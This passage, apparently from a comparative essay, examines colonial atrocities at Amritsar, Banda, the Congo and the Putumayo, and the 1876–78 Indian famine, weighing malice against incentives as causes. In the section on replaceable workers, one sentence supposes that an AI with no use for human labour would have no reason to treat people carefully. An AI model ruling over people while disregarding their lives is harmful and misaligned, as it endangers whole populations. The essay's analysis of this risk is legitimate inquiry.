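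Dyer took command in Amritsar on the evening of 11 April. On the 12th he considered firing on a hostile crowd but decided he ought to warn people first. On the 13th he went round the city with an official who announced a ban on gatherings of four men and said troops would disperse any such gathering by force of arms. They skipped large parts of the city because the day was getting too hot for the soldiers. The minority report estimated that 8,000 to 10,000 people could have heard the announcement, and villagers kept arriving for a religious festival and a cattle fair.

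That afternoon between 10,000 and 20,000 people gathered in the Jallianwala Bagh, an area of waste ground almost enclosed by buildings, with few ways out. Dyer arrived with 50 riflemen and two armoured cars with machine guns, but the cars were too wide for the entrance. Within about thirty seconds, and without warning, he ordered his men to fire. The crowd had no guns and began to run at once. The soldiers kept firing for about ten minutes, using 1,650 rounds, while Dyer redirected their fire to wherever the crowd was thickest. He told the committee he would probably have used the machine guns if he could have got the cars in.

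The official count was 379 dead, at least 87 of them from outside the city, but it may well be too low. The Punjab government did not start counting until the summer, when it invited people to report who had died at a meeting it had treated as a crime to attend. According to History Today's *'Amritsar 1919' and 'The Patient Assassin' review*, the historian Kim Wagner estimates that 500 to 700 died. The committee guessed that three times as many were wounded as killed.

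Dyer marched his men away without doing anything for the wounded. "It was not my job," he told the committee. He said that the hospitals were open, but also that the wounded stayed away because they would have been arrested. The committee's majority thought nobody had proved that the wounded suffered for lack of treatment. But an eyewitness quoted in 1914-1918-online's *Understanding the Amritsar Massacre* said many people had to leave their dead and wounded behind because they feared soldiers would shoot them after the eight o'clock curfew. At ten that night Dyer marched through the city to check that people were obeying the curfew, and found the streets empty.

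### Martial law and the crawling order

The government declared martial law in Amritsar and Lahore, the provincial capital, on 15 April, and soon after in three other districts. On 19 April Dyer posted soldiers at two points in the lane where the mob had attacked Sherwood. He told them to turn Indians back and to make any who had to pass go on all fours. About 50 people crawled before the Punjab government had the order withdrawn on 26 April.

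They included six men whom the police were holding for the attack. Soldiers flogged them, officially for a breach of prison discipline, at a whipping post that Dyer had put up where Sherwood fell. A court convicted them of the attack only later. People who lived in the lane had to use it to fetch food. Dyer had assumed their houses had back doors. When he learned he was wrong, he said going over the roofs was only a slight inconvenience.

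Other officers imposed similar humiliations. In Gujranwala, north of Lahore, a General Campbell complained that Indians were failing to maintain "the dignity of that Government". He ordered them to get down from their horses and carriages, lower their umbrellas and salute whenever they met a British officer. A Captain Doveton made convicted prisoners touch the ground with their foreheads, and had one man write a poem in praise of martial law and read it out in the market. In Lahore, students had to attend four roll calls a day, so many walked about 16 miles a day in the heat. Officers had people flogged for breaking the curfew or refusing to sell milk, but also for failing to salute or being disrespectful to a European.

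### Dyer's testimony and his defenders

In a report to his superiors that August, Dyer wrote that his aim had become to produce "a sufficient moral effect" throughout the Punjab, rather than to disperse the crowd. By "moral" he meant an effect on people's morale. When a member of the committee asked whether he had meant to strike terror, he replied, "Call it what you like. I was going to punish them." He agreed that he could quite possibly have dispersed the crowd without firing, but said that "they would all come back and laugh at me" and he would have been making a fool of himself.

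The majority criticised Dyer for giving no warning and for continuing to fire as the crowd fled, which it called "a grave error". It accepted that he honestly believed he was doing his duty. The minority called his conduct "inhuman and un-British" and compared it with German atrocities in Belgium. It objected that he had punished people for riots that many of them had taken no part in. Both groups condemned the crawling order.

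The army made Dyer give up his command, but he had many supporters in Britain. *Punjab Rebellion*, a press report from May 1920, said military opinion backed him. In July the House of Lords voted by 129 to 86 to deplore his treatment as unjust, and readers of the *Morning Post*, a conservative newspaper, gave about £26,000 to a fund for him. His defenders argued he had prevented a second Mutiny. The committee's majority had already rejected that argument, because nobody had shown that a conspiracy to overthrow British rule existed before the riots.

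### Fear, terror or temperament

Wagner (2019), in *Amritsar 1919*, argues that fear led Dyer to give the order to fire, and that this fear came from a way of thinking much older than the riots. In the American Historical Association's summary of his case, memories of 1857 haunted the British, who kept expecting another revolt, while most Indian nationalists were still asking for the kind of self-government that Canada had. Wagner also doubts that Dyer planned a massacre. Dyer did not know the Bagh or how small its exits were, and may have taken the meeting for a direct challenge.

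Dyer had some grounds for alarm. Rioters had cut telegraph wires and attacked trains, there was a rumour that Indian troops had seized the fort at Lahore, and he worried that rebels might cut him off. But he did not claim to have feared the people in front of him, and when the committee asked whether he had considered the risk of an attack on his men, he said no. It is easier to believe that he feared a wider revolt. Officials who credited him with stopping another Mutiny were evidently thinking about 1857.

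The minority instead explained the shooting as deliberate terror. Its members pointed out that Dyer had about four hours to think between hearing of the meeting and setting out, and that he went with his mind made up. They blamed a fixed belief that India could be governed only by force. Dyer's own statements support them, but he made them months later, after his superiors had praised him, when he had a reason to present the shooting as policy even if he had given the order in alarm. The two explanations are compatible, since an officer who expects a revolt may use terror to prevent it.

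A third possibility is that Dyer was unusually harsh. Events in Ahmedabad, in western India, give this some support. Rioters there also killed a European and burned government buildings, and the army announced that it would fire on any gathering of more than ten people. But the committee found no case in which soldiers fired without warning because of that announcement. Police and troops fired 748 rounds over several days and killed 28 people. The authorities let Gandhi return to calm the city, and the riots stopped. British officers in Ahmedabad also knew about 1857, so that memory did not by itself lead to massacre.

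Dyer's temperament cannot be the whole explanation either. The next day, his divisional commander and Sir Michael O'Dwyer, the province's lieutenant-governor, approved of the shooting. O'Dwyer told the committee that Amritsar "as a whole" had committed murder and rebellion. On 14 April an airman bombed two villages and a school near Gujranwala. Fear of revolt probably made such measures acceptable in the Punjab, while Dyer's character had more to do with how long the firing went on.

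### Whether a ruler without pride would have given the same orders

A ruler who felt neither anger nor pride could still have ordered a shooting to deter revolt if he believed it would work. The evidence on whether it did is mixed. Amritsar stayed quiet afterwards, and the Government of India thought that Dyer had checked the disturbances, but one of its members, Muhammad Shafi, thought the shooting had caused the later riots in three other districts. The longer-term effects were plainly bad for British rule. Dalrymple (2019) writes that the poet Rabindranath Tagore returned his knighthood, the Nehru family turned radical overnight and Gandhi lost his faith in British justice. A calm ruler who foresaw these effects might therefore have followed the example of Ahmedabad, but calm alone would not have enabled him to foresee them.

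Pride may have affected the shooting as well. Dyer's fear that the crowd would laugh at him sounds personal, although he could have meant that a government that doesn't carry out its threats soon loses its authority. A ruler without vanity would have shared that concern about authority. But if Dyer's fear was personal, such a ruler would at least have tried a warning, since he would have lost nothing by looking foolish.

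Humiliation can be a means of control, so the crawling order could make sense even to a ruler who didn't care about rank or insult. The majority report observed that the government depended on most people taking its authority for granted, because there were so few Europeans in the country. When people have to show submission in public, everyone can see that their neighbours are submitting too, and a revolt looks less likely to succeed. Humiliating people also takes fewer resources than killing them. It works as control only if they mind being humiliated, and the ruler has to know that they do.

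Campbell's saluting order fits this explanation fairly well, since he said he was protecting the government's dignity and people could avoid punishment by obeying. The crawling order fits it badly, because it fell on Indians who happened to live in the lane, not on people who had done something they could have avoided. By then Amritsar had been quiet for six days, and the police already held the suspects. Dyer said he had only wanted to close the street, but the soldiers could have done that by turning people back.

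Dyer had also chosen the exact place where Sherwood fell, which suggests that he wanted to repay the injury and have the other side know it. Gidney (2019), in *Book Review*, likewise describes the humiliation as retribution. O'Dwyer's response supports this reading. He defended the shooting as the decisive blow against rebellion, yet he disapproved of the crawling order as soon as he heard of it. Although he was willing to rule by intimidation, he apparently saw no use for the order.

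Nobody died from having to crawl, so a comparison based on deaths would leave this harm out. The committee found that the order was still causing bitterness and racial ill-feeling long after its withdrawal. It hurt people by treating them as inferior. A ruler who did not understand insult, or gave it no weight, could also humiliate people by accident through rules adopted for convenience. An officer with no wish to degrade the students in Lahore, for instance, might still have made them walk to their roll calls.

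If Dyer and his colleagues had had no pride to avenge, they would probably not have issued the crawling order, flogged people for disrespect or used most of the punishments Doveton invented. They could still have banned meetings, imposed a curfew and flogged people for breaking it, because they had practical reasons for these measures. A ruler without such pride could also have ordered a massacre, if the ruler thought it would prevent a revolt. Pride also had little to do with what happened to the wounded. Dyer left them in the Bagh because he did not think helping them was his job, and the curfew kept their families away.

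## Killing for profit: the Banda Islands, the Congo Free State and the Putumayo

Dyer was trying to hold a province, while the companies that took over the Banda Islands, the rubber forests of the Congo and the Putumayo region of the Amazon wanted something to sell, and judged their men by how much they delivered. These places were among the worst for colonial cruelty, though they should have been milder than the others if malice had caused most of it. The two rubber cases are also puzzling because the people who died were the ones who collected the rubber, so the companies seem to have acted against their own interest.

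### Nutmeg and the conquest of Banda

The Banda Islands are a small group about 2,000 kilometres east of Java. In the early seventeenth century they produced all the world's nutmeg and mace, two spices from the same tree. The Bandanese had no king. Their leading men, the *orangkayas*, had grown rich by trade and met to negotiate with foreign merchants. According to *Debating Natural Law in the Banda Islands* (van Ittersum, 2016), the islanders traded their spices for rice from Java and cloth from India, and by then produced little of their own food, so they could not simply stop trading.

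The Dutch East India Company (VOC) wanted to be the only buyer of Bandanese nutmeg. In April 1608 its directors told Pieter Verhoef, who was already sailing to Asia with a fleet, to build forts in the region with the inhabitants' consent and keep the trade for the company alone. The Bandanese preferred several buyers, since the English paid better and Asian traders brought rice. They signed exclusive contracts under pressure and then broke them. One treaty of 1616, which *Treaties, Trade and Violence* describes as the company's standard template, committed them to hand over all their nutmeg to the Dutch and sell none to the VOC's European or Asian competitors.

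Jan Pieterszoon Coen, who became the VOC's governor-general in Asia, thought such treaties worthless without force. In October 1620 he wrote to the directors that the company had to conquer Banda completely and populate it with other people. He arrived in February 1621 with sixteen warships and nearly a thousand soldiers, and in March his men took Great Banda, the largest island, in two days. The orangkayas accepted his terms, but most of the islanders fled to the hills. Coen's men tortured the orangkayas into confessing to a conspiracy, and he had more than forty of them executed. He shipped nearly 800 of their relatives to Batavia (now Jakarta), where the company used them as slaves. His soldiers then swept the island and destroyed its villages. Atlas of Mutual Heritage's *Banda Lontor* attributes most of the deaths to hunger and hardship among those who had fled to the hills.

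Van Ittersum puts the original population at about 15,000, of whom about 1,000 remained on the islands. Nobody knows how many of the other 14,000 died, were enslaved or escaped. Coen reported about 2,500 deaths on Great Banda from hunger, misery and the sword combined. The Dutch historian Marjolein van Pagee began her book on the conquest believing that 14,000 had been killed. She explains in Histori Bersama's *Preface of the Indonesian translation of Banda* that she changed her mind when three descendants of Bandanese families told her their ancestors had moved to other islands beforehand. In an interview with Janti (2024), *New book offers new perspective on Banda massacre*, she insists that these people left deliberately to save their families, culture and religion. Family memory cannot establish how many got away in time. Dhont (2023), in *Genocide in the Spice Islands*, calls the conquest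 a genocide, and Coen's letter of 1620 supports him at least in showing that Coen wanted the Bandanese gone as a people.

The company divided the nutmeg groves into plots and gave them to European tenants, many of them its own former soldiers. It brought in enslaved workers from all over Asia and made some of the surviving Bandanese teach them how to produce the spices. By 1638 about two-thirds of the people on the islands were slaves.

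### Verhoef's death as a motive

Coen may also have wanted revenge. He was in the islands as a junior merchant in 1609. In May of that year the Bandanese invited Verhoef to negotiate, asked him to leave his soldiers behind, and killed him and several members of his council in an ambush. They killed forty more Dutchmen over the following days. Verhoef's successor immediately declared war to avenge them. In the treaty he obtained that August, the Dutch claimed the island of Nera "by reason of the murder of Admiral Verhoeff".

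Revenge plainly set off the war of 1609, but it explains the conquest of 1621 less well. The directors had demanded exclusive trade a year before Verhoef died, and by 1614 they had decided they had to conquer all the islands even if this destroyed the population. An Indonesian account published by Histori Bersama links Coen's brutality to the ambush, but it attributes fairly cold reasoning to him. In this account, he concluded from the events of 1609 that the VOC could control the spice trade only by evicting or killing the inhabitants. A man with no grudge could have concluded the same if he took the ambush merely as evidence that the Bandanese would not keep agreements.

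Coen's critics inside the company did not think much better of the Bandanese. Artus Gijsels, an official on the nearby island of Ambon, objected to the policy of driving Asian traders out of the region. He complained that it had more than doubled the price of rice there, and wrote that "God does not bless such usury". But Mostert (2023), in *Spice War*, notes that Gijsels also called the Bandanese a "heap of scoundrels" and thought the war against them necessary. Gijsels criticised the beheading of the orangkayas in the same report, so he apparently accepted the conquest but disliked how Coen had carried it out.

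The VOC used similar methods again after Coen's death in 1629. By 1655 it had emptied West Seram, a clove-growing area near Ambon, and scattered the few people left among households on other islands so that they would lose their name as a people. Mostert told Leiden University (2023) that what Coen did on Banda had horrified some VOC officials, while others mainly saw it as an effective way to solve problems. Officials could copy it without sharing any feelings Coen had about Verhoef.

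If the Bandanese had not killed Verhoef, the company would still have wanted its monopoly, and the islanders would still have sold to its rivals. Anger may have mattered more in the torture and executions, but these were also useful to the company because the orangkayas were the people best able to organise resistance.

### How rubber quotas led to severed hands

King Leopold II of Belgium owned the Congo Free State, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, as his personal colony from 1885 to 1908. He had won the consent of the other European powers by promising to end the slave trade and keep the country open to merchants of all nations. The colony cost him a lot of money at first. In 1891 and 1892 he declared all its land and raw materials to be state property. The pneumatic tyre had just created a large demand for rubber, which grew wild in the Congo's forests. In 1892 he granted two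 big rubber concessions in the north to the companies Abir and Anversoise.

The economists Lowes and Montero describe the system in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*. Each company received the sole right to collect rubber in a river basin and permission to use force. In exchange, the state took 2% of the profits, and Leopold was a majority shareholder in both companies. The companies set up posts in the forest, each with one or two European agents. The agents counted the adult men in the surrounding villages and set a quota, usually about 4 kilograms of dried rubber per man every two weeks, which counted as a tax. As the nearest vines gave out, men had to go further. Around Baringa, in the Abir concession, they spent about ten days out of every fourteen in the forest.

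The agents earned more if their post delivered more rubber. They could not follow hundreds of men into the forest, so they relied on armed sentries. A new post had between 25 and 80 sentries with rifles, and another 65 to 100 with older guns lived in the villages. The companies recruited the sentries from other parts of the Congo because outsiders would be more willing to hurt the villagers. In terms of the weights described earlier, the companies were looking for men who gave almost no weight to the villagers' welfare.

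When a man brought in too little rubber, the sentries might flog him, imprison him or hold his family hostage until he made up the difference. They also imprisoned chiefs whose villages fell short, including 44 chiefs around a single post in July 1902. If villagers fought back, the sentries could call in the Free State's army.

The head sentry in each village, the *kapita*, set out to break the authority of its elders. He made them carry soil and rubbish alongside slaves, and took their wives and daughters. This was public humiliation, like the crawling order at Amritsar, but it was useful because it left nobody in the village with the standing to organise a refusal.

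The best-known cruelty of the Free State, the severing of hands, came from a rule about ammunition. To prevent soldiers from wasting cartridges, their superiors required a human hand for every bullet they used. One Abir post received 17,600 rifle cartridges in 1903. The soldiers smoked the hands to preserve them, and the European agents collected them. A soldier who had used a cartridge to hunt still had to produce a hand, and the easiest way to get one was to mutilate a living person.

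None of this required anyone to hate the Congolese. Shareholders wanted dividends, agents wanted bonuses, and sentries had to deliver the rubber but could also rob the villages they guarded. Some of these men were surely sadists, and the system gave them plenty of opportunity, but it would have worked without them.

### The Casement report and the Commission of Inquiry

Roger Casement, the British consul in the Congo, travelled through the rubber districts in 1903, and Britain published his report early in 1904. He had known the river in the 1880s. The town of Lukolela, which he remembered as having 5,000 people in 1887, now had fewer than 600. He blamed the decline on sleeping sickness and lack of food as well as the demands of officials. He also recorded what villagers and missionaries told him about hostages, killings and severed hands, including the story that soldiers cut hands from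 living people to account for cartridges they had fired at game.

Leopold's supporters accused Casement of exaggerating. Under pressure from Britain, the king appointed a Commission of Inquiry of a Belgian, an Italian and a Swiss to hear witnesses in the Congo. Its 1905 report confirmed most of what Casement had described, including the crushing labour tax, the hostages and the violence of the sentries. The commissioners disagreed with Casement about the severed hands. They thought soldiers had generally cut them from people who were dead or seemed to be, and that no European had ordered the mutilation of living people as a punishment.

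Leopold had chosen the commissioners, so the abuses they confirmed are hard to dispute. They may have been too lenient on the Europeans in their finding about the severed hands, since Europeans collected them. But if that finding is broadly right, it is more consistent with the ammunition rule than with a taste for mutilation.

### Villages on either side of the concession border

Lowes and Montero studied the long-term effects of the concessions on the Congo. Companies usually asked for the places richest in resources, so simply comparing concession areas with the rest of the country would be misleading. The borders of Abir and Anversoise were more arbitrary. Leopold's officials defined them by river basins when Europeans had hardly explored the interior, and the lines do not match ethnic boundaries or modern political ones. Villages just inside and just outside should therefore have been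 much alike before 1892. As far as Lowes and Montero could check, they were, with no significant difference at the border in rainfall, altitude, suitability for malaria, earlier losses to the slave trade or population density.

They then used a method called regression discontinuity to look for a sudden change at the border. Their data came from household surveys in 2007 and 2014, which covered 85 clusters of households within 100 kilometres of the line. People just inside the former concessions had about 1.4 fewer years of schooling than people just outside (the average was about five) and were about 26% poorer. Women and children there were also about nine percentile points lower in height for their age. The companies had left in 1906, more than a century before the surveys, after only fourteen years there.

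River basins might differ from the land around them for natural reasons, so Lowes and Montero repeated the comparison for the country's other major basins, and most showed smaller effects. The survey organisers had shifted the recorded locations by up to 10 kilometres to protect privacy, but leaving out the households nearest the border did not change the results. Lowes and Montero found no evidence that missions or later colonial investment had favoured one side.

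Lowes and Montero also interviewed 520 people in Gemena, a town near the concession border that migrants settled after the concession period. Chiefs in villages inside the old concessions were 35 percentage points less likely to be elected than chiefs outside, and they provided fewer services such as road repair. The researchers think this is because sentries replaced chiefs who resisted with men who would enforce the quota. People whose families came from inside the concessions trusted others more and were more willing to share money, perhaps because their ancestors had to depend on each other when their chiefs could not protect them.

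The study measures poverty today, so it cannot show how many people the sentries killed. It does bear on motive. Leopold ruled both sides of the border, so his character cannot explain the gap in poverty between the villages inside and those outside. The cause must be something that applied only inside the border, most likely the companies' sole rights, their quotas and their licence to use force.

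### How many people died

The usual figure for deaths in the Congo is 10 million. Lowes and Montero use it in one place for the number of people who died between 1880 and 1920, about half the population, and in another for the number killed by the brutality of rubber collection. The second claim is far stronger, because the forty years include more than a decade before the concessions and another after Leopold gave up the colony, and Abir and Anversoise covered only part of the country.

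Nobody counted the Congo's population in 1880, so any estimate of the loss depends on a guess about the starting point. Officials took the first rough census in the 1920s and arrived at about 10 million. If 20 million people lived there in 1880, the population fell by 10 million, but if 12 million did, it fell by 2 million. Published estimates of the loss range from about 1.5 million to 15 million.

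The causes are also hard to separate. Men who spent most of their time looking for rubber could not clear fields, and sentries took the livestock. Hunger made people more likely to die of disease, above all sleeping sickness, which was spreading at the time. Some people fled, and with the men away or dead, women probably had fewer children. Hunger and disease may well have killed more people than shooting and flogging did, as in the German camps. The quotas still caused many of those deaths by keeping people from growing food.

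### How much Leopold mattered

Belgium took the Free State over from its ruler in 1908, which offers one way to test whether his character made it more brutal than other colonies, as some people conclude. Belgium announced a break with the past, but *After Red Rubber*, which examines three incidents in the Aruwimi District, in the north-eastern forest, between 1908 and 1914, finds that concession companies kept using violence and the army kept suppressing resistance ruthlessly. Morris, in *A Forgotten Ethnocide*, credits Casement's report with improving conditions in the Congo. Both accounts can be true if the improvement was slow and uneven.

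Even where violence did decline, the cause may have been falling profits from rubber rather than Leopold's departure. By 1905 the companies had nearly exhausted the rubber in the northern concessions, and after 1910 plantations in Asia brought the price down sharply. Agents therefore had less to gain by terrorising a village in 1912 than in 1900.

Lowes and Montero note that France, Britain, Germany and Portugal also gave concessions to private companies in Africa, and that these commonly involved violence and the use of chiefs as enforcers. Leopold never visited the Congo, so he could not have been cruel to anyone there in person.

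Leopold did design the system, however, and took much of the profit. A king content with less might not have granted the concessions, and one who answered to a parliament might have had to end them sooner. He had also wanted to make Belgium a colonial power, so a desire for status among Europe's rulers may have helped start the enterprise. These are reasons to blame greed, ambition and the lack of any check on him. The quotas and bonuses would have been the same without whatever ill will he felt towards the Congolese.

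### Taussig on the Putumayo

The Putumayo is a river in the western Amazon, and around 1900 both Peru and Colombia claimed the land along it. The Peruvian trader Julio César Arana controlled the rubber there and forced the Huitoto and neighbouring peoples to collect it. His firm became the Peruvian Amazon Company, which had an office in London and several British directors. In 1910 the British government sent Casement to investigate the company.

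Casement found much the same methods as in the Congo. The Harvard Crimson's review of Jordan Goodman's *The Devil and Mr Casement* lists gang rape, deliberate starvation and the burning of children's hands and feet until they revealed where their parents were hiding. The purpose was to make people too frightened to fall short of their quotas. Casement wrote that in ninety-nine cases out of a hundred the company's men flogged people "to make the Indian bring in more rubber", or to keep them in dread of the local agent, and not to punish any offence.

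His report put the population of the region at 50,000 in 1906 and 8,000 in 1911, a fall of 84%. Neither number came from a census, and some of the missing people had probably escaped into the forest. Even so, in five years the company had lost most of the people whose labour it depended on.

The anthropologist Taussig (1984), in *Culture of Terror—Space of Death*, concludes that profit cannot explain this violence. The forest had plenty of rubber but few people to gather it, so the company needed above all to keep its workers. Its agents nevertheless maimed and killed some and drove others away. Taussig reasons that a businessman who wanted rubber would have protected his workers, so Casement was too quick to see a commercial purpose behind the torture.

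Taussig looks for the cause in what the company's men believed. They were a few outsiders living among people they feared, and they told each other stories about cannibals and coming revolts. These stories made extreme cruelty seem a reasonable response to people they saw as savages. In his view, torture became part of how these men lived and kept their hold over others, and it went on whether or not it produced more rubber. He does not deny that they wanted rubber, but he thinks this motive alone cannot explain what they did.

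If he is right, the Putumayo is good evidence for the objection to the colonial comparison, because fear and racial fantasy led the killers to destroy people they would have kept alive if they had been motivated only by greed.

### Agents with no stake in the future

Taussig's argument works only if the men who decided on the violence also bore the cost of a dead worker. The station chiefs on the Putumayo did not own the company. They earned a commission on the rubber they delivered, and most hoped to make money quickly and leave, so they could profit from violence even if it ruined the company.

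Suppose an agent has 1,000 workers, and under mild treatment each brings in 60 kilograms of rubber a year. Under terror each brings in 150 kilograms, but 40% of the workers die or flee every year. These invented figures show how the incentive changes over time.

| Years at the post | Total rubber, mild treatment | Total rubber, terror |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60,000 kg | 150,000 kg |
| 3 | 180,000 kg | 294,000 kg |
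| 6 | 360,000 kg | about 358,000 kg |
| 10 | 600,000 kg | about 373,000 kg |

An agent who plans to leave after three years profits much more by using terror, though an owner who plans to stay for ten should stop him. The agent doesn't have to enjoy the cruelty or believe stories about cannibals, as long as he gives the workers' lives no weight and expects somebody else to deal with the empty villages.

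Owners could be short-sighted for good commercial reasons too. Lowes and Montero, who write about the Congo and do not discuss Taussig, list conditions under which they expect a concession to do this kind of damage, including that the product needs hardly any investment, that the market favours taking it quickly, and that outsiders do the extracting. These conditions held on the Putumayo. Wild rubber was valuable only until the new plantations in Asia came into production, so the owners had little reason to keep their workers alive beyond that point.

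The company's directors did not act as if they feared losing its workforce. Morris quotes an accuser who told them they were "far better informed than I am" about the murders, mutilations and rapes. They may have known less than the accuser claimed, since several were in London and had never seen the region. But an owner with a long-term interest in the workers would have tried to find out.

This reply explains why the company used up its workers, but not everything its men did to them. Witnesses also accused agents of killing people for amusement, which brought in no rubber. In *Un monstruo absoluto*, Páramo Bonilla writes about Armando Normand, a station chief who horrified and fascinated people more than anyone else accused. The commission system can explain why the company kept a man like Normand as long as he delivered, but not why he behaved as he did, and Taussig is more convincing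 on such cases.

The Congo suggests that the incentives mattered more. Quotas, payment by output and wild rubber led to flogging and hostage-taking there too, on another continent and under different managers. The comparison doesn't refute Taussig, because Europeans also told stories about cannibals in the Congo. But he has to explain why the terror so often took forms that brought in rubber, as when an agent burned a child to find her parents and put them to work.

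### Workers who could be replaced

The VOC and the rubber companies treated local populations differently because they needed different things from them. Abir and Anversoise wanted the Congolese to stay where they were, since bringing tens of thousands of outsiders into the forest and feeding them there would hardly have been profitable. The companies used village censuses to control movement and held chiefs responsible for the missed quotas of men who had moved away, which gave the chiefs a reason to stop people from leaving. Coen wanted to get rid of the Bandanese and could replace them. The nutmeg trees stood in groves on a few small islands, ships could bring slaves there from anywhere in Asia, and a few surviving islanders were enough to teach the newcomers the work.

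The need for Congolese labour gave the population some protection, since nobody in charge wished to remove them all, but it protected individuals much less. Killing one man could frighten twenty others into the forest to collect rubber, and his wife was more useful to the company as a hostage than free and growing food. Children and old people could not collect rubber at all, so the need for labour gave them little protection.

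The company also needed the slaves who replaced the Bandanese, but it could easily buy more. To keep about 4,000 of them on the islands, it had to bring in some 200 every year. Müller was in roughly the same position at Lüderitz, where he asked for new prisoners when the ones he had were dying. When an employer has no sympathy for his workers, how carefully he treats them depends on how hard they are to replace. An AI that had no use for human labour would not have this reason to treat people carefully.

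However, rulers did not always kill people they had no use for. When the rubber ran out, Abir and Anversoise left the Congo. They had no more use for the villagers, but the villagers were not in their way. The Bandanese were in the VOC's way, because they lived among the trees it wanted and kept selling the nutmeg to other buyers.

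## The famine of 1876–1878 in British India: deaths from withheld relief

The rubber companies left the Congo's villagers alone once they had no use for them. In southern India, millions of people died of hunger and disease between 1876 and 1878 after the rains failed. The British had no wish to kill or remove them, but the government they needed food or wages from was determined to spend as little as possible. The famine shows that a ruler can let millions die through neglect, with hardly any violence and little sign of malice.

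### Drought, prices and exports

The summer monsoon failed over much of southern and central India in 1876, and then the winter rains failed too. The city of Madras, now Chennai, recorded 6.3 inches of rain that year, against an average of 27.6 inches over the previous decade. The famine was worst on the Deccan, a dry plateau that the British governed mainly through two provinces, the Madras and Bombay presidencies. The famine eventually affected an area with about 58 million people.

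Other parts of India had food. *Victoria's Ghosts* (Davis, 2001) notes that their rice and wheat harvests had been above average for three years. But landless labourers lost their wages when work in the fields stopped, just as prices were rising. A British official had written in 1861 that India's famines were "rather famines of work than of food". *Famine Prevention in India* (Dreze, 1988) finds that most later writers agreed with him.

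Merchants used the new railways to move grain out of the drought districts into central depots and held it there for higher prices. They also shipped a record 320,000 tons of wheat to Europe in 1877–78. That wheat would have fed about 1.3 million people for a year at a pound and a half per person per day. Keeping it in India would have helped but could not have ended the famine, and the people who most needed it had no money to buy it.

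### Non-interference and the tests for relief

Lord Lytton, the viceroy and head of the British government in India, ordered that there should be "no interference of any kind" to bring down the price of food. Like Adam Smith, he thought high prices would attract imports and make people eat less. When the Duke of Buckingham, the governor of Madras, started to buy grain, Lytton's government opposed him. Digby, a Madras newspaper editor, mentions in *The Famine Campaign in Southern India* (1878) a rumour that inflated Buckingham's 30,000 tons to 300,000.

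High prices attract grain only to people who can pay. Because the government would not lower prices, a labourer's survival depended largely on what he could earn on its relief works, where people broke stones and dug canals. Early in 1877 Lytton sent Sir Richard Temple, the lieutenant-governor of Bengal, to cut the cost of these works. The government was planning a war in Afghanistan and intended Indian taxpayers to pay for it.

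Temple struck half a million people off the relief works during a quick tour of the eastern Deccan. He also introduced a "distance test" in Madras. Officials refused work to able-bodied adults and older children within ten miles of their homes, on the assumption that only people in real need would travel so far. A "labour test" required hard work in return for a bare subsistence wage. Both tests could exclude the people in most danger. In the Bombay presidency, a British journalist found officials turning away anyone who was too starved to do heavy labour. Dreze adds that people in rural India usually left home only when they were already very weak.

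The government gave its officials contradictory instructions. In January 1877 it announced that "human life shall be saved at any cost and at any effort", but Temple's instructions said that saving life "irrespective of cost" was beyond the government's power. In May, Lytton reprimanded the Madras officials for "uncalled for relief", which left them in little doubt that limiting costs took priority.

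### What the Temple wage would buy

Temple cut the daily food allowance for men on the relief works to one pound of rice, and people soon called the new rate the "Temple wage". According to the Environment & Society Portal's *Government response*, each man also received one anna, a sixteenth of a rupee, while women and working children received slightly less. The table compares this ration with others of the time. Most of the figures come from Davis, and the energy values are rough estimates for the rice alone.

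| Who received it | Rice per day | Other food | Energy from the rice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief workers under Temple, 1877 | 1 lb | none, but one anna in cash | 1,600 kcal |
| Madras relief workers after a later increase | 1¼ lb | 1½ oz of pulses | 2,000 kcal |
| Indian emigrants resting on board ship | 1¼ lb | 1 lb of pulses, mutton, vegetables and condiment | 2,000 kcal |
| Relief workers under Temple in Bengal, 1873–74 | 1½ lb | pulses | 2,400 kcal |
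| Convicts | 2 lb | not stated | 3,200 kcal |

Davis says the pound of rice supplied less than half the energy that the Indian government now recommends for a man. A small man needs less than that standard, but more than half of it, and these men were doing heavy work. Rice is also low in protein. W. R. Cornish, the sanitary commissioner of Madras, warned that people who ate nothing else would quickly deteriorate.

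In June 1877 an unsigned column in the Allahabad *Pioneer*, *A Pound of Rice*, replied in Temple's defence with figures for 534 Indian convicts in Bombay who had gained weight while doing hard labour. The convicts averaged 105 pounds on arrival, and the columnist argued that Europeans needed more food because they were heavier. But the nitrogen in the convicts' diet corresponds to about 82 grams of protein a day, while a pound of rice contains about 32. The columnist said that relief workers could buy the whole prison diet with their wages, so the argument depended on what the extra anna would buy. Grain prices then doubled again in the second half of 1877.

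In Bombay, thousands of labourers abandoned the works, held mass meetings and sent telegrams to the viceroy and to members of parliament, but got nothing. The Madras government took Cornish's side and raised the ration by the end of May. By then more than half the people in some of its camps were too weak to work. Cornish calculated that they were dying at an annual rate of 94%, or about 8% a month, faster than prisoners died at Windhoek in September 1906. According to post-mortem examinations, starvation was the main cause. Many people were starving when they arrived, so the ration cannot account for all these deaths, but a larger one would have given them a better chance of recovering.

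Estimates of the death toll range from 5.6 million to 9.6 million. The lowest comes from official estimates for the British provinces. The demographer Arup Maharatna estimated about 8.2 million deaths, roughly one in seven of the people in the affected area. Officials registered deaths poorly, and every estimate depends on assumptions about how many people would have died in a normal year. Cholera and malaria killed many of the victims. The one-pound ration probably caused fewer deaths than the late start of relief and the refusals, because it lasted only a few months in Madras and many people never reached the relief works.

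### The same official in Bihar, 1873–74

Three years earlier Temple had handled a famine very differently. When drought ruined much of the harvest in Bihar and Bengal, in the north-east, he imported half a million tons of rice from Burma. He opened relief works and gave food to people who could not work. The official record lists 23 deaths from starvation. That count is surely incomplete, and some modern estimates put the excess deaths in outlying areas and neighbouring princely states in the hundreds of thousands. But historians generally agree that Temple prevented mass death in the districts he was responsible for.

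Lord Salisbury, the minister for India in London, had urged him to act. Salisbury never felt free of blame for a famine in Orissa, on the east coast, during an earlier term in the same post. He had accepted his advisers' view that he need not intervene. "I did nothing for two months," he said later. By then the monsoon had closed the ports, and a million people were said to have died.

Temple's success almost ended his career. Critics in London called him extravagant, and *The Economist* complained that he had taught Indians to think it was the government's duty to keep them alive. By 1877 he wanted to restore his reputation, which gave him a personal interest in being strict, much as Solf had one in being lenient in Samoa. Lytton boasted that he could not have found a better man "to help us save money in famine management", and *The Times* remarked on how easily Temple had reversed his principles.

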